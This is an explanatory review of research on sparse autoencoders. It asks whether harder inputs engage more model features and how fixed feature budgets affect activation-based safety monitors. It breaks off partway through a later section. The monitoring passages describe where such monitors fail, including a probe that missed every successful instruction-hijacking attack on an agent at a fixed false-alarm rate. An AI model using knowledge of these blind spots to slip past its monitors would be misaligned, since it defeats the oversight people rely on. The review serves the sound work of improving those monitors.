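# Does the number of concepts a language model uses vary with task difficulty, and does it matter for monitoring?

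## What does it mean to count the concepts a model uses?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes many intermediate numbers to make each prediction, and interpretability researchers try to turn those numbers into something a person can read. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal state at each point in a text as a short list of features, many of which a person can name, such as "French" or "refusal". In many versions the list has the same length everywhere, so a comma in a shopping list gets as many features (64, for example) as the decisive step of a proof. If hard inputs involve more concepts than easy ones, a fixed-length list describes them less completely, and a safety system that relies on the list could miss something important. Whether hard inputs do involve more concepts is an empirical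 question, and researchers disagree about it partly because they count different things under the same name.

### Activations and superposition

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each token that could come next. Each activation has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, and thousands in current models.

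Most numbers in a model's activations do not stand for a single concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a network can store more of these directions than the space has dimensions, which they called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data, the benefit of storing more concepts outweighed the interference only when concepts were rare. Given five concepts and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the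 two most important concepts and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Rarity matters because interference gets worse as more concepts are present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −½, so setting negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If two concepts are present at strength 1, each reads as only ½. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same zero vector that an input with no concepts would produce. Concepts are therefore harder to read when more of them are present, which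 is a reason to care about the count that doesn't depend on any interpretability tool.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, each meant to stand for one concept. There are usually many more features than the activation has coordinates. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation one might expect to be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. The SAE has to find such directions from unlabeled activations.

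It has two parts. The encoder computes a coefficient for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the features back together, each multiplied by its coefficient:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation, z the list of coefficients and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b and c are learned offsets. A feature is active on an input when its coefficient is not zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

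loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the active features do not reproduce. The second term penalizes the size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty also shrinks the coefficients that survive. Gao and colleagues replaced it with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The researcher picks k, and every token gets that many features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes TopK alongside designs that share a budget across a batch of inputs or learn a threshold for each feature, so that the count can vary between inputs. Every design needs some limit. Gao and colleagues point out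 that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of coordinates in the activation. A good reconstruction is then no longer evidence that the dictionary has found anything.

The number of features active on an input is its L0. Many papers, including *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), use L0 for the mean over many inputs, which is better called average L0. The two are equal for a TopK autoencoder because it activates a fixed number of features on every input. An L0 of 64 from a TopK autoencoder is therefore a setting that someone chose, and it gives no information about how many concepts the model used.

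### A small example

Suppose the activation on the "Canada" token consists of exactly three features at right angles to one another: "country" at strength 3, "North America" at 2 and "starts with C" at 1. With one axis per feature, the activation is (3, 2, 1). An SAE with a perfect dictionary and k = 2 keeps the two largest coefficients and returns (3, 2, 0). The error, (0, 0, 1), has a squared length of 1, compared with 14 for the whole activation, so the SAE leaves out about 7% of the squared length.

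That 7% is all of one concept. The reconstruction contains no trace of "starts with C", and the rule discarded it because its coefficient was small, which is no guide to whether the answer depends on it. (If the user has asked for countries beginning with C, it does.)

With k still at 2, the error depends on the input. A token with only the first two features has no error. One with six features, at strengths 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, loses 4 of its 17 units of squared length, or 24%. Across all three tokens, the loss is 5 units out of 44, or about 11%, which describes none of them well.

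Researchers usually report a pooled figure of this kind, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the average squared error by the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E stands for an average over inputs. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. FVU can flatter an SAE for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in some models a handful of abnormally large values puts nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly and gets the credit. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall while leaving 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained.

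The example also assumes a perfect dictionary, but in real SAEs one concept can be spread across many features, and one feature can carry information about several concepts. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs typically built the one dominant direction out of dozens of features (between 38 and 106, depending on the model), and that hardly any of these features reappeared when they repeated the training from a different random start. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the opposite problem, absorption, in which a specialised feature represents some of what a broader feature would otherwise represent. For example, a "Canada" feature might carry the information that Canada is a country, and the "country" feature would then stay off. L0 counts the active entries in a particular dictionary, so how well it tracks the number of concepts depends on how good that dictionary is.

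### Four quantities that share a name

"The number of concepts a model uses" can refer to any of these:

- features active in a dictionary, which is L0;
- features that an answer causally depends on, which together with their connections make up a circuit;
- coordinate concentration, or how far a few coordinates of an activation hold most of its squared size;
- intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a cloud of activations varies locally.

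A feature can be active and make almost no difference to the output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on single neurons that respond to French text. Deleting one such neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Coordinate concentration depends on how the features lie relative to the axes. A single feature along the first axis of a plane gives the activation (1, 0), with everything in one coordinate. Turning the feature by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which is spread evenly over two coordinates even though there is still only one feature. Coordinate concentration is easy to confuse with low L0 because SAE researchers call an activation's description "sparse" when L0 is low, whereas *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sparsity" for coordinate concentration.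 The paper's slogan, "the harder the task, the sparser the representation", describes the coordinates of the last-layer activation, so it could be true even if hard tasks involve more concepts.

Intrinsic dimension is a property of a set of activations, so a single input does not have one. Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane, but an SAE could well use seven features to represent it.

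### What makes an input hard

"Difficulty" is no better defined. Jin and colleagues say that it has no single rigorous formal definition for language models, and they study several ways of making a task harder, including adding wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and supplying context that contradicts what the model has learned. Five meanings recur in the wider literature.

The most local measure is surprisal, which applies to one token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. The surprisal of a word made of several tokens is the sum of their surprisals, which is how *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) computes it for readers of Chinese. Psycholinguists use surprisal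 to measure how hard people find a word to process, but *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) reports that it underpredicts the trouble people have with sentences that lead them into a wrong parse.

A second meaning is the complexity of a text as rated by a judge. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had the model GPT-4.1-mini score 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density. A page of contract law would presumably score high even if it contains no problem to solve, while a difficult question in number theory can be one line of plain words.

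Another measure of difficulty is a problem's graded level. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has five levels running from basic arithmetic to competition questions. These grades reflect what people find hard, which only partly matches what is hard for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this with linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions trained on activations to predict some property of the input. The probes used activations recorded before the model began to answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The two measures of difficulty also diverged more at higher levels of reasoning. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for contest problems rated by human performance and 0.58 for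 a set rated by other language models' attempts. Ratings of the second kind are noisy, which may account for some of the gap. Even at level 5, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 48% of its attempts in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026). An effect that appears at level 5 is therefore an effect of problems that people find hard, which may or may not be hard for the model.

The number of reasoning steps is a separate quantity. A question about the birthplace of a film's director takes two look-ups, however simply it is phrased. Jin and colleagues controlled the number of steps directly by training a small model on an artificial web of facts, with rules of varying length that chain relations together.

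Finally, an input can be hard because it is far from the training data. A trivial question in a rare dialect may be further away than a difficult one in standard English. This distance is the hardest of the five to measure, since outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. As a stand-in, Jin and colleagues used combinations of rules outside their toy model's training distribution.

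### Hard problems, easy tokens

Some of these meanings apply to a token and others to a whole problem, while an SAE assigns features token by token. This mismatch greatly affects what an average shows. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's output as it reasoned through problems from two years of the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. For each token they computed the entropy, which is the average surprisal over the model's predicted probabilities for that token. Slightly over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that the prediction was almost certain. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, a little less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 in natural logarithms). The near-certain tokens were things like word endings and parts of formulas, while the uncertain ones were often words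 such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", where the argument could change direction.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found the same imbalance in other reasoning traces, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. So a solution to a very hard problem consists mostly of tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose the pivotal fifth of the tokens in such a solution involved 100 features each and the rest involved 50, the same as in ordinary prose. The average would be 60, only 20% higher than in ordinary prose, even though the count had doubled at the pivotal tokens.

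High-entropy tokens are not necessarily where the model does its reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews competing accounts and finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks a real branching point in the reasoning or just uncertainty. Predictability is also a poor guide to how much computation a token required. The final digit of a correct answer may be nearly certain because the model has already done the computation that determines it.

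### What a monitor does

A monitor is a system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags those that need attention. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a typical activation monitor in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe takes only about a millionth of the compute needed to classify the same text with a medium-sized language model.

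The probe outputs a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also raises the false-positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad input scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5.

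A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a worse result from a test in which planted instructions try to hijack an AI agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set in advance to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 successful attacks. AUROC averages over all pairs of bad and harmless inputs, whereas an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about how the bad inputs compare with the highest-scoring harmless ones. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor checks a harmless task at ten points, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm,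 the chance of at least one is 40%.

The feature budget affects monitors that read SAE features, because they receive only the active coefficients. It doesn't affect a linear probe on raw activations, which uses the whole vector, including whatever an SAE would have left out. In the "Canada" example, a monitor for "starts with C" would have received a zero, and no threshold could have recovered the signal.

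## Do harder inputs get more features when the number is free to vary?

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of features for every token, so it can't show whether hard inputs need more features than easy ones. Several newer designs fix only the average number, so they can use fewer features on some tokens and more on others. If the number rises with difficulty, the activations of harder inputs take more features to describe, and perhaps involve more concepts. How strong this evidence is depends on what determines the number, which differs greatly between designs.

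### One budget for a whole batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) makes a small change to TopK. An SAE processes activations in batches during training (4,096 activations per batch in the paper's experiments). BatchTopK pools the coefficients of all n activations in a batch, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero, whereas TopK ranks each activation's coefficients separately. This still leaves an average of k features per activation, but some activations can have more than others.

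The three tokens from the "Canada" example show when this helps. Their features have strengths (3, 2, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1). With k = 3, TopK leaves a slot unused on the second token and drops three of the third token's six features, for a total squared error of 3. BatchTopK shares nine slots across the three tokens. Six go to the features of strength 3 and 2, and the other three go to features of strength 1. Only two features are left out, so the error falls to 2.

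With k = 2 the advantage disappears. All six slots go to the coefficients of size 3 and 2, two for each token, as they would under TopK. The third token has three times as many concepts as the second, yet both get two features. So equal feature counts don't show that two inputs involve equally many concepts, because k may be too small to include the weaker ones.

Pooling also has an awkward side effect: the features of one text depend on which other texts are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled ranking with a single threshold, θ. They find the smallest coefficient that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

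θ = E[min{zᵢⱼ : zᵢⱼ > 0}]

Here zᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature j on activation i, and E averages over batches. Once θ is set, a feature is active when its coefficient exceeds θ. This rule, called JumpReLU, returns z unchanged if z is above the threshold and zero otherwise. An earlier design, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a separate threshold for each feature and directly penalizes the number of active features. It also lets this number vary between inputs, but researchers can't set the average in advance and have to try different penalties until they get the average they want.

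Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 features, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models, and replacing the real activations with its reconstructions degraded the models' predictions less. On Gemma, BatchTopK also reconstructed better than JumpReLU SAEs at every setting, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the smallest k, 16.

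The count ranged from one feature on some tokens to more than 80 on others. A separate peak at the low end came from the start-of-text token, a marker placed before every text. The model hasn't processed any text at that point, so there is little to describe. Using fewer features on this token can't account for much of the improvement. In a full-length sequence of 128 tokens, cutting the marker from 32 features to one frees about a quarter of a feature for each of the other 127 tokens.

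Bussmann and colleagues conclude that their method can "allocate more latents to complex samples and fewer to simpler ones" ("latents" are features). However, they didn't measure complexity, and their only example is the start-of-text token. That token is easy because it is always the same, so it is weak evidence about whether the decisive step of a proof gets more features than a comma.

### Features and tokens as a matching problem

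Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, called it Mutual Choice, and described the general problem it solves. A batch has B tokens, the dictionary has F features, and M matches are allowed, where a match means that a feature is active on a token. The encoder scores each token-feature pair, and the score is the feature's coefficient on that token before any coefficients are set to zero. The problem is to choose the M matches that give the best reconstruction.

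Solving it exactly is impractical, because the value of one match depends on which others are made. Ayonrinde therefore assumes that larger coefficients matter more, so that the best choice is the set of matches with the highest total score. The designs then differ only in the extra rule they impose:

- TopK allows each token at most k features, so M = kB.
- Feature Choice allows each feature a set number of tokens, m, so M = mF.
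- Mutual Choice limits only the total, so the M highest scores win wherever they fall.

Feature Choice is mainly meant to prevent dead features, which never become active and so waste part of the dictionary. It requires every feature to match some tokens in each batch, and Ayonrinde reports no dead features even in a dictionary of 34 million. Giving every feature the same quota of tokens worked badly because some concepts are much more common than others. Ayonrinde got better results with quotas that follow a Zipf curve, in which a few features get large quotas and most get small ones. Under Feature Choice, the number of features on a token depends on how its scores compare with other tokens' scores for the same features.

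Ayonrinde's distribution of feature counts, from GPT-2 Small, also had two peaks. The lower one again came from the start-of-text token, which received about ten features. Ayonrinde points out that one feature should be enough, because the token's activation is identical every time. The count was therefore about ten times too high in one of the few cases where the right number is known.

According to Ayonrinde, the freed features go to "more difficult" tokens, meaning tokens that are harder to reconstruct. Tokens that need more features to reconstruct will tend to get more when the method is free to supply them. It remains an open question whether those tokens are also harder as measured by surprisal or problem level.

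Suppose the dictionary is perfect and its features are at right angles. Leaving out a feature with coefficient z then adds exactly z² to the squared error, so for a given total number of active features, keeping every coefficient above a global threshold θ gives the smallest total error. A feature therefore counts as active if it removes at least θ² of squared error, which means the count depends on the size of the coefficients as well as on the number of concepts.

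With a threshold of 1.5, the token with strengths (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) gets two features. If its activation were twice as long, all six coefficients would clear the threshold and the count would triple, although the concepts would be the same. Ayonrinde prevents this by first rescaling every activation to length 1. But under a global threshold, the count can then fall as the number of concepts rises, because m equally strong features that share a length of 1 each have a coefficient of only 1/√m. With a threshold of 0.1, 64 such features would all be active, at 0.125 each, while 144 would all be inactive, at 0.083 each. Real coefficients are far less even, so a drop to zero is unlikely.

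Ayonrinde acknowledges that a feature with a small coefficient may be critical in a particular context, and that methods that favor large coefficients will tend to miss it. Letting the number of features vary would keep "starts with C" in the "Canada" example only if the threshold were below 1.

### A count set by rated complexity

The AdaptiveK method takes the opposite approach, measuring a text's complexity first and using the result to set the number of features. Yao and colleagues built it on GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the complexity of 260,000 texts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their rating prompt gave 25% of the weight to conceptual density, 20% each to vocabulary and syntax, 15% to specialist knowledge, and 10% each to logical structure and reliance on outside context.

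They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation of the text's last token. The rank correlation between its predictions and the ratings was 0.76 for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, 0.81 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.82 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. The typical error was between 1.1 and 1.4 points. So a model's activations contain a good deal of information about another model's rating of a text's complexity.

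Finally, a sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, turns the predicted rating c into a number of features:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5)))

u = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

The variable u is the predicted rating rescaled from 0 to 1, and s controls how steep the curve is. Yao and colleagues set k_min to 20, k_max to 320 and s to 6. With these settings, the SAE keeps the 34 features with the largest coefficients when the predicted rating is 0, the top 170 when it is 5 and the top 306 when it is 10.

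The paper shows six example texts run through Pythia-160M. The two rated 0 activated 91 and 103 features, the two rated 5.5 activated 159 and 194, and the two rated 9.6 activated 269 and 294. (The paper's prose gives the highest count as 394, which is above the cap of 320 and presumably a misprint.) Across the whole test set for Gemma-2-2B, the average k rose from 112 for texts rated between 0 and 2 to 275 for those rated between 8 and 10.

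The formula itself produces this pattern, which Yao and colleagues present as a sign that complex texts need more features. The smallest and largest k they plot for Gemma-2-2B are 34 and 306, and anyone can calculate both from the settings without training an SAE. If they had rated the texts for politeness instead, and a probe had learned to predict those ratings, polite texts would have received more features. The count also reflects the probe's errors. GPT-4.1-mini rated one text 0, but the text had 91 active features, which under the formula means the probe must have predicted a rating of at least 3.

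Only the quality of the reconstruction can show whether the extra features were needed. If moving features from simple texts to complex ones lowers the error while the average count stays the same, the features helped more on the complex texts. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower error than seven other designs, including TopK and BatchTopK, at similar average L0. But AdaptiveK is also trained differently. For example, its training adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients and ends with a stage that adjusts the probe and the SAE together. The paper doesn't report a run of the same procedure with k held constant, so the improvement could come from any of these differences.

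The small training set makes this more of a concern. Each text contributed only its last activation, so every SAE in the comparison learned from 250,000 activations, while SAEs in a standard benchmark learn from 500 million. With so little data, a change to the training procedure could easily matter more than how the features are distributed.

One of Yao and colleagues' robustness checks comes closer to isolating the effect. On Gemma-2-2B they varied the steepness s, which changes how strongly k responds to the predicted rating:

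| Steepness s | Range of k | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 118–267 | 203 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 80–304 | 222 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Making k respond much more strongly to complexity raised explained variance (1 minus the FVU, so higher is better) by only 0.004, even though the average k also rose by 44. In another check, raising k_max increased the average k from 214 to 313 and explained variance from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, 44 more features alone should have added about 0.011. This calculation is rough because the differences are small and the paper gives no error bars. Still, if the extra features were very important for complex texts, the steeper settings should have produced a clearly larger improvement than they did.

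Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the ratings describe whole texts. A text cut off after 1,024 tokens can end on a comma or mid-word, and that last token gets a budget based on everything before it. The method can also be applied at other positions, but on Gemma-2-9B, k ranged only from 267 at the tenth token to 290 at the thousandth. Wang and colleagues found that in mathematical reasoning, a minority of tokens are uncertain while many are nearly certain, and a measure this stable is poorly suited to that pattern. It also measures task difficulty poorly, since vocabulary and syntax make up 40% of the weight and logical structure only 10%.

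### A count learned from the reconstruction error

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, avoid the circularity by leaving out the ratings. A small neural network reads the activation x and predicts how many features it needs:

k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max

MLP is the small network, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. The cap, k_max, is twice the target average. When in use, the SAE rounds k̂ to a whole number and keeps that many of the largest coefficients.

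Such a network is hard to train because each feature is either kept or dropped. A slight change in k̂ usually changes nothing, so the training algorithm gets no signal about whether to raise or lower it. Stępień and colleagues therefore use a soft cut-off for most of the training, which gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. As the cut-off gets sharper, the SAE can pass information through features with tiny weights, which defeats the purpose of a budget. For the last part of training, they freeze the small network and switch to a hard cut-off.

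The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS + γL_aux

S = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(β(E[k̂] − k)))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the last one revives dead features. S is the budget penalty, where E[k̂] is the average predicted count and k is the target. It is close to zero while the average is well below the target and grows roughly in proportion to the excess once the average is above it. β sets how sharp the transition is. Since the penalty applies only to the average, the network can predict 100 features for one activation and 20 for another if that lowers the total error.

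Training uses no measure of complexity, so a correlation between k̂ and complexity would be real evidence. Stępień and colleagues looked for one mainly by inspecting examples, using SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Images with the highest k̂ mostly contained text or several objects, while those with the lowest showed one thing, often a bird, against a plain background. The researchers also simplified some of the complicated images. Blurring parts of an image, cropping them out or filling them in to match the background lowered k̂ more than covering them with black rectangles, perhaps because the rectangles' sharp edges register as content.

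For language, the paper shows sentences with different values of k̂ and reports that the count is higher when understanding the sentence takes more context and knowledge. It concludes that the count "correlates closely with both visual and textual complexity", but it reports no correlation coefficient and no test on texts of graded difficulty. The image results are plausible and the masking experiment supports them, but the claim about text rests on a few examples.

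Their reconstruction results are more informative. This table shows explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the average number of active features in parentheses:

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 (20.0) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.821 (18.0) |
| 40 | 0.857 (40.0) | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.846 (36.7) |
| 80 | 0.882 (80.0) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.874 (74.4) |
| 160 | 0.904 (160.0) | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.891 (152.7) |
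| 320 | 0.927 (320.0) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.920 (302.4) |

BatchTopK, which uses a single threshold, explained more variance at every setting than SoftSAE, which trains a network to predict the right number of features. In the last row, their average feature counts are practically equal, and BatchTopK leads by 0.008. At a target of 160, SoftSAE used two more features and still explained less.

BatchTopK matched or slightly exceeded TopK's explained variance with 3% to 6% fewer features, which gives some idea of the disadvantage of a fixed count. If tokens differed enormously in how many features they needed, and the threshold could detect this, the saving should have been larger. The small saving is evidence against the idea that a fixed count explains most tokens badly. A minority of inputs could still be seriously short of features, because an average can hide a large loss on a few tokens,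 as the pooled figure did in the "Canada" example.

SoftSAE's features showed less absorption than BatchTopK's at all five settings, with a score of 0.093 against 0.116 at a target of 80, and 0.029 against 0.072 at 320. Absorption leaves some features off when their concepts are present, so less of it should make the feature count a better guide to the number of concepts, even if the reconstruction is slightly worse.

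### Is the variation under a global threshold incidental?

Stępień and colleagues motivate their design with an objection to BatchTopK. They acknowledge that the number of features it uses varies, but call the variation "largely incidental rather than a principled adaptation to input complexity". They argue, without testing it, that an activation may have many large coefficients because of noise or because several features duplicate one another, rather than because it involves many concepts.

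Some evidence suggests that feature counts can include redundant features. The start-of-text token took ten features in Ayonrinde's SAE when one should have been enough, and Delisle and Tan found dozens of features building a single dominant direction. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) also found noise in which features are active. It tested a TopK SAE, trained on GPT-2 with 128 active features per token, on paraphrases of the same text. Paraphrasing most often displaced the active features nearest the cut-off. A TopK SAE replaces each displaced feature with another, so the count stays the same. A global threshold makes no such replacement, so the count would rise or fall with the wording. A difference of a few features between two tokens therefore probably means nothing, but this noise is much less likely to explain a range from one feature to more than 80.

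The reconstruction results, however, imply that the number of features BatchTopK uses on each token at least loosely follows how much that token's activation gains from more features. Each additional feature on a token usually removes less error than the one before it, so moving features between tokens at random would raise the total error. BatchTopK moved features between tokens, yet its error was slightly lower than TopK's.

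"Incidental" is too strong if the purpose is to reconstruct activations, but fair if the purpose is to measure complexity. The second criticism also applies to SoftSAE, because its small network is trained to lower the same reconstruction error and will assign extra features to a duplicated or unusually long activation if they lower that error enough. Both methods measure how many features are useful for reconstructing an activation, given a penalty for using more, and that number may not be related to how hard the input is.

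Letting the number of features vary doesn't guarantee that every token is explained equally well either. With a threshold of 1.5, the six-feature token in the worked example still loses 24% of its squared length, while the two-feature token loses nothing. Evening out the error would require a method that keeps adding features until the remainder is small enough, as some versions of matching pursuit do. All these designs still require someone to choose the average number of features or the penalty that determines it, and a bad choice can spoil the dictionary itself.

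### A free count on scrambled text

*From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It uses an older kind of SAE, trained with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which leaves the number of active features free to vary with each input. The researchers trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, using ordinary educational web text. They then cut the text into chunks and shuffled them, using smaller chunks to make the text less orderly. Shuffling 30-word chunks leaves most sentences partly intact, while shuffling single words produces a random list.

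At layer 9 the average count rose with every step:

| Text | Average L0 at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71 |
| Chunks of 10 words | 80 |
| Chunks of 6 words | 91 |
| Chunks of 2 words | 130 |
| Single words | 149 |

Layer 11 had the largest relative increase, from 32 features to 86. The count hardly changed in the first three layers, which makes sense if those layers mainly process individual words, since shuffling doesn't change the words. Nothing in the method links the count to disorder, so the circularity objection to AdaptiveK doesn't apply here. The increase was also steady, so it is unlikely to be noise.

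Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model uses more concepts as its input becomes less structured, as though it were representing interpretations that the text doesn't support. That may be right, but the SAE could produce the same numbers even if the model used no more concepts. The SAE was trained on ordinary text, so its dictionary may fit activations from scrambled text poorly and need many loosely related features to reconstruct them. Activations with larger norms would also raise the count, because a fixed penalty removes fewer features when the coefficients are larger. The paper reports how well the SAEs reconstruct activations from ordinary text, with 81% of the variance explained at layer 9. The same measurement on scrambled text would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

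The explanations have much the same practical consequence for someone who uses a TopK SAE. If scrambled text takes twice as many features to describe, a feature budget suited to ordinary text will probably leave out more of the scrambled text.

The result's implications for difficult tasks are less clear. A list of shuffled words is hard to predict and unlike the training data, but it poses no problem to solve. A difficult proof does pose a problem, but it is orderly and most of its tokens are easy to predict. The experiment is therefore evidence about difficulty in the sense of surprisal or distance from the training data, though it measures neither directly. It provides little evidence about problem level or the number of reasoning steps.

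The same paper also has a result for ordinary inputs, although it comes from an image model. Suresh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether CLIP would mislabel an image, using only the number of active features at layer 6. It reached an AUROC of 0.65 on unaltered images, and a more elaborate one based on which features were active did no better. The count therefore weakly predicted CLIP's errors, which are the most relevant kind of difficulty for a monitor. The researchers don't say, though, whether mislabeled images had more features or fewer. Their SAEs were also barely sparse, with more than 960 features active at layer 6, where each activation has only 768 numbers. Shuffling small patches of the images raised the count by 4% at that layer and by less than 1% at every other layer.

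None of these papers plots the count for each token against its surprisal, or compares counts between easy and hard problems from a graded set such as MATH-500. Someone may have made the comparison elsewhere, but it isn't among the tests researchers normally use to judge these designs. It would take little compute, because one pass of a text through a model gives both the surprisal of each token and the activation from which an SAE produces a count. The researcher would also have to record each activation's length and reconstruction error. Otherwise, longer activations or a poorly fitting dictionary could explain a higher count on hard tokens, just as they could explain the higher count on scrambled text.

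## Do harder inputs make a model's internal states more concentrated or more spread out?

A feature count depends on the dictionary that produced it. Some researchers skip the dictionary and measure activations directly. Jin and colleagues found that harder tasks make a model's last activation more concentrated, with more of its squared length in a few coordinates. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that the activations of less predictable texts vary in more independent directions. Both results can hold, although they seem to conflict, because neither measures how many concepts a model uses.

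### How to measure concentration

The main measure that Jin and colleagues use is Top-k Energy, the share of an activation's squared length that lies in its largest k% of coordinates:

Top-k Energy = Σ_{i∈T} hᵢ² / Σᵢ hᵢ²

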